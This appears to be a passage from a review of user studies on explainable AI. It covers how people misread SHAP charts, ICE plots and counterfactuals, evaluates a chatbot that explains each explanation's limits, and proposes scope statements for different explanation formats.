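The four explanations differed in form as well as in the inputs they covered. The researchers chose different forms because forcing a decision tree and a counterfactual into the same one would have made at least one of them hard to read. The statements that people judged also differed between explanations. The study therefore can't show whether global or local explanations lead to more out-of-scope readings.

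The scores for stated information suggest that scope was not the main influence. They differed by 32 percentage points between the two explanations of one patient and by 18 points between the two explanations of the whole model.

The comparison between the decision surface and the counterfactual does hold scope constant, because each covered one patient and two features. In the decision-tree group, both came with the same unsupported statement about BMI and glucose. People recognised that the statement was unsupported more often with the counterfactual. Perhaps they took the chart for a complete picture but could easily see that a sentence about one possible change was partial. Participants rated counterfactuals as less detailed than the other explanations, which fits this idea but doesn't prove it.

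### How people fill the gaps

In 2026, Xuan and colleagues interviewed nine people without training in machine learning to find out how these mistakes arise. The participants examined a model that scored applications for a higher credit limit from 0 to 100 and approved those with at least 50. An applicant called Alex had scored 31. Participants saw three local explanations of this score, one at a time: a SHAP bar chart, a counterfactual, and a set of individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots. ICE plots, the same kind of graph as ceteris-paribus profiles, show how the score would change if one feature changed.

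For each explanation, participants had to say which features had mattered most, whether a feature had helped or hurt Alex, what would happen if it increased, and what Alex could do to reach 50. None of the explanations could answer all four questions. Participants usually answered correctly when the information was there. When it wasn't, they rarely noticed, and invented a rule for working it out:

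- All nine judged a feature's importance from the slope or shape of its curve.
- Seven assumed that the features in the counterfactual were the most important ones.
- Four used the sign and size of a SHAP contribution to decide what would happen if the feature changed.
- All nine assumed that Alex's curves would apply to other applicants.

These rules are hard to give up because they are sensible guesses. But the first rule fails for the second example house, where the curve for bathrooms rises although their SHAP contribution is zero. The curve and the contribution measure different things, and a reader would need to know how the computer calculated each to see why they differ.

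Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky". They borrow the term from software development, where an abstraction leaks if people can't use it properly without knowing the details it was meant to hide. By this definition, an explanation may be adequate for one question and leaky for another.

The researchers then tried two ways of correcting the mistakes. They first put all three explanations on one dashboard. Together, the explanations contained the answers to all four questions, but participants tended to stick with a favourite and use the others to confirm what they already believed. One participant had ranked the features from the curves and took a similar ranking in the SHAP chart as proof that this method was valid. Another couldn't make sense of the SHAP chart and ignored it.

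Next, participants used a chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation. This made the information easier to find, but the chatbot did not explain why the original explanation couldn't provide it. One participant read about SHAP contributions and still preferred to rank features by their curves. Another was confused when a global ranking differed from the local one.

The interviews are good evidence of how people reason but weaker evidence about the two remedies. The paper doesn't report how many mistakes each remedy corrected, and participants had already defended their answers twice before the chatbot appeared.

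*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) also found little benefit from ordinary chatbots, in a larger experiment where 306 people judged loan applications with an AI's advice. Participants had no explanations, a dashboard of explanations, or one of three chatbots. Users of the two scripted chatbots did not report significantly better understanding than users of the dashboard. The third chatbot used a language model, and the features its users named as important matched the SHAP ranking less well than those named by the other groups with explanations. This measures understanding imperfectly, because participants were asked what had influenced their own decisions.

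The results on reliance are more worrying. When people's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, they kept their answer 57% of the time without explanations, 29% with the dashboard and 11% with the language-model chatbot.

Chatbots can do better if they help people understand the specific explanation they have been given. In *Conversational Explanations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot to answer follow-up questions about explanations of image classifiers, and removed training examples that a detector had flagged as false. In a test with 60 people, those who used this chatbot improved their comprehension more than those who used a standard model or read background material.

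### A chatbot that explains the limits

Xuan and colleagues used what they had learned from the interviews to build Explanation Navigator. This chatbot works in four steps:

1. It identifies what the user wants to know.
2. It checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer that, using stored notes on the explanation's purpose, how the computer produces it, and what it can't support.
3. If there is a mismatch, it tells the user why.
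4. It then shows a complementary explanation, meaning one that does contain the answer.

For example, someone looking at Alex's curves may ask which feature mattered most. The chatbot replies that the curves can't rank the features because each curve comes from changing only one feature, and then shows a SHAP chart. A language model interprets the question and writes the reply, but separate programs calculate the explanations.

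The researchers tested the chatbot online with 316 people, most of whom knew little about AI. Each person saw either SHAP charts or curves. A third had only the charts or curves and a short note on what they showed. Another third also used a version of the chatbot that stopped after the third step, and the rest used the full version. People with a chatbot had to ask it several questions about each of two sample applicants.

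Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants. They could see the explanation but could not use the chatbot. The correct answer to six of the questions was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| Questions answered correctly | Explanation only | Limits explained | Limits explained and second explanation shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart: not answerable | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
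| Curves: not answerable | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| SHAP chart: answerable | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |

People recognized 21.0 percentage points more of the unanswerable questions for SHAP charts, and 17.9 more for curves, when the limits were explained. Also showing a second explanation added 16.0 and 26.3 points, respectively. These effects are large, especially since people no longer had the chatbot's help. Even with both, people drew an unsupported conclusion on more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

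The paper also reports overall accuracy, but two of its figures for SHAP charts, 49.3% and 76.0%, do not match the table, which implies about 44% and 72%. The separate scores are more informative because overall accuracy combines people's ability to read an explanation with their knowledge of its limits.

With SHAP charts, people who used a chatbot did better on the answerable questions, so their higher scores did not come only from choosing "cannot tell" more often. That alone would have made them do worse on those questions.

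Practice is harder to rule out, because only the chatbot groups were told to find out what the explanation could and couldn't show, and the suggested questions closely resembled those in the quiz. These groups also spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the others. But everyone had read that the quiz was about whether the chart contained enough information, and those with only an explanation still did very badly.

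No group saw a second explanation without hearing about the limits of the first, so the experiment can't show how much of the full chatbot's success depends on explaining those limits. The researchers left out such a group because an ordinary chatbot had failed in the interviews, but nine interviews are weak evidence that it would fail in general.

The study tested two types of explanation, both local, and no global, subglobal or incremental ones. Only two of the six unanswerable questions asked whether a pattern held for other applicants, and the paper doesn't report separate scores for them. Participants took the test immediately, so it is unknown how long the benefit lasts. They also didn't have to predict the model's scores for new applicants without an explanation of those scores, so it is unclear whether recognising an explanation's limits improved their understanding of the model.

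The chatbot itself makes mistakes. In a random sample of 100 user questions, it chose the right tool for 83. A wrong choice could give someone a new misconception, which they might trust more because the chatbot seems to account for the limits of explanations.

### A written note

A fixed note would be much cheaper than a chatbot, and some evidence suggests one can work. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) asked people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. An AI had predicted that he earned less than £30,000. Some participants also saw counterfactuals, such as that the AI would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant.

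In a first experiment with 93 people, those who saw the counterfactuals were more willing to recommend such changes to Tom than those who saw only the AI's prediction. But they were not significantly more likely to think that the features went together with high salaries. The counterfactuals apparently made the features seem like causes of high salaries.

In the second experiment, half of the 271 participants also saw a note stating that AI systems learn correlations, and that the explanations describe these correlations, not what causes higher salaries. Among people who saw counterfactuals, the note reduced willingness to recommend the changes (*p* = 0.01) to about the level of those who had seen only a prediction.

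The note dealt with one specific mistake, and participants saw a reminder of it before answering the questions, so some may have worked out which answers the researchers wanted. The 2026 experiment is stronger evidence that explaining limits helps, because people had to apply what they had learned to new cases. But its chatbot explained a limit only when someone's question made it relevant, so the experiment doesn't show that a printed list of limits would work as well.

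### Pairing explanations

*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) argues that stating an explanation's limits is not enough, because a full list of what it leaves out would overwhelm people, and readers who know what information is missing still don't have it. The paper proposes pairing each explanation with a second one that provides the missing information readers are most likely to invent.

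The second explanation should add new information at a different level of detail, but share enough with the first for people to connect the two. Suppose a model predicts someone's risk of a heart attack, and cholesterol makes the largest contribution. The person might conclude that lowering cholesterol is the only way to reduce the predicted risk. A counterfactual could show that a small reduction in blood pressure together with more exercise would also reduce it. The contributions prevent the person from assuming that blood pressure and exercise mattered most to the original prediction.

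The proposal expresses the value of a second explanation *Y*, given a first explanation *X*, as

*IG*(*Y*, *X*) = *H*(*Y*) − *I*(*X*; *Y*)

Here *H*(*Y*) is the amount of intelligible information in *Y*, and *I*(*X*; *Y*) is the amount the two explanations share. The best pair does not have the highest value of the formula, because some overlap helps people connect the explanations. The notation comes from information theory, but the paper gives no procedure for calculating these quantities for a real explanation, so the formula is more useful as a checklist than as a measurement.

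The 2025 paper included no user study, and the later interviews cast doubt on whether pairing explanations is enough. The dashboard contained the combination that the paper recommends, contributions and a counterfactual, yet people used one explanation to confirm their misreading of another. The 2026 experiment supports a modified version of the idea, in which people first learn why the original explanation can't answer their question.

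### A statement of scope for each format

None of these studies tested the four formats against each other, but their results suggest what a statement of scope should contain. It should tell readers which inputs the explanation covers, and warn them about the mistake they are most likely to make. For the example model, the statements could be:

| Format | Possible statement |
|---|---|
| Global | "These amounts are a compromise across all houses. The estimate is typically $25k off, and extra space in your house may add more or less than shown." |
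| Subglobal | "Use this list only for houses below 2,500 square feet. Larger houses have their own list." |
| Local | "These amounts explain this house. They also work for other houses of 2,500 square feet or more, but not for smaller ones." |
| Incremental | "Start with the general amounts. If the house has 2,500 square feet or more, apply all the changes too." |

The local statement would take the most work to produce. LIME and SHAP don't find the boundary at 2,500 square feet, so a designer would have to run the model on other houses to see where the explanation stops being accurate. Adding the boundary to LIME's factors would make them half of a subglobal explanation. For a more complicated model, the accurate region might be so small that the statement would have to be "this house only". That would stop readers from using the amounts for other houses, but give them nothing to use instead.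 The designer could follow Explanation Navigator's approach and add the factors for the other group of houses.

Subglobal and incremental explanations include a rule about where their numbers apply, but readers can still mistake the model's amounts for market values. Every format therefore needs a reminder that the two differ, like the note about correlations in the salary experiment.

Bo and colleagues (2024) came close to testing whether people notice such limits. Their screening test included an unanswerable question, but they did not report how many people got it right.
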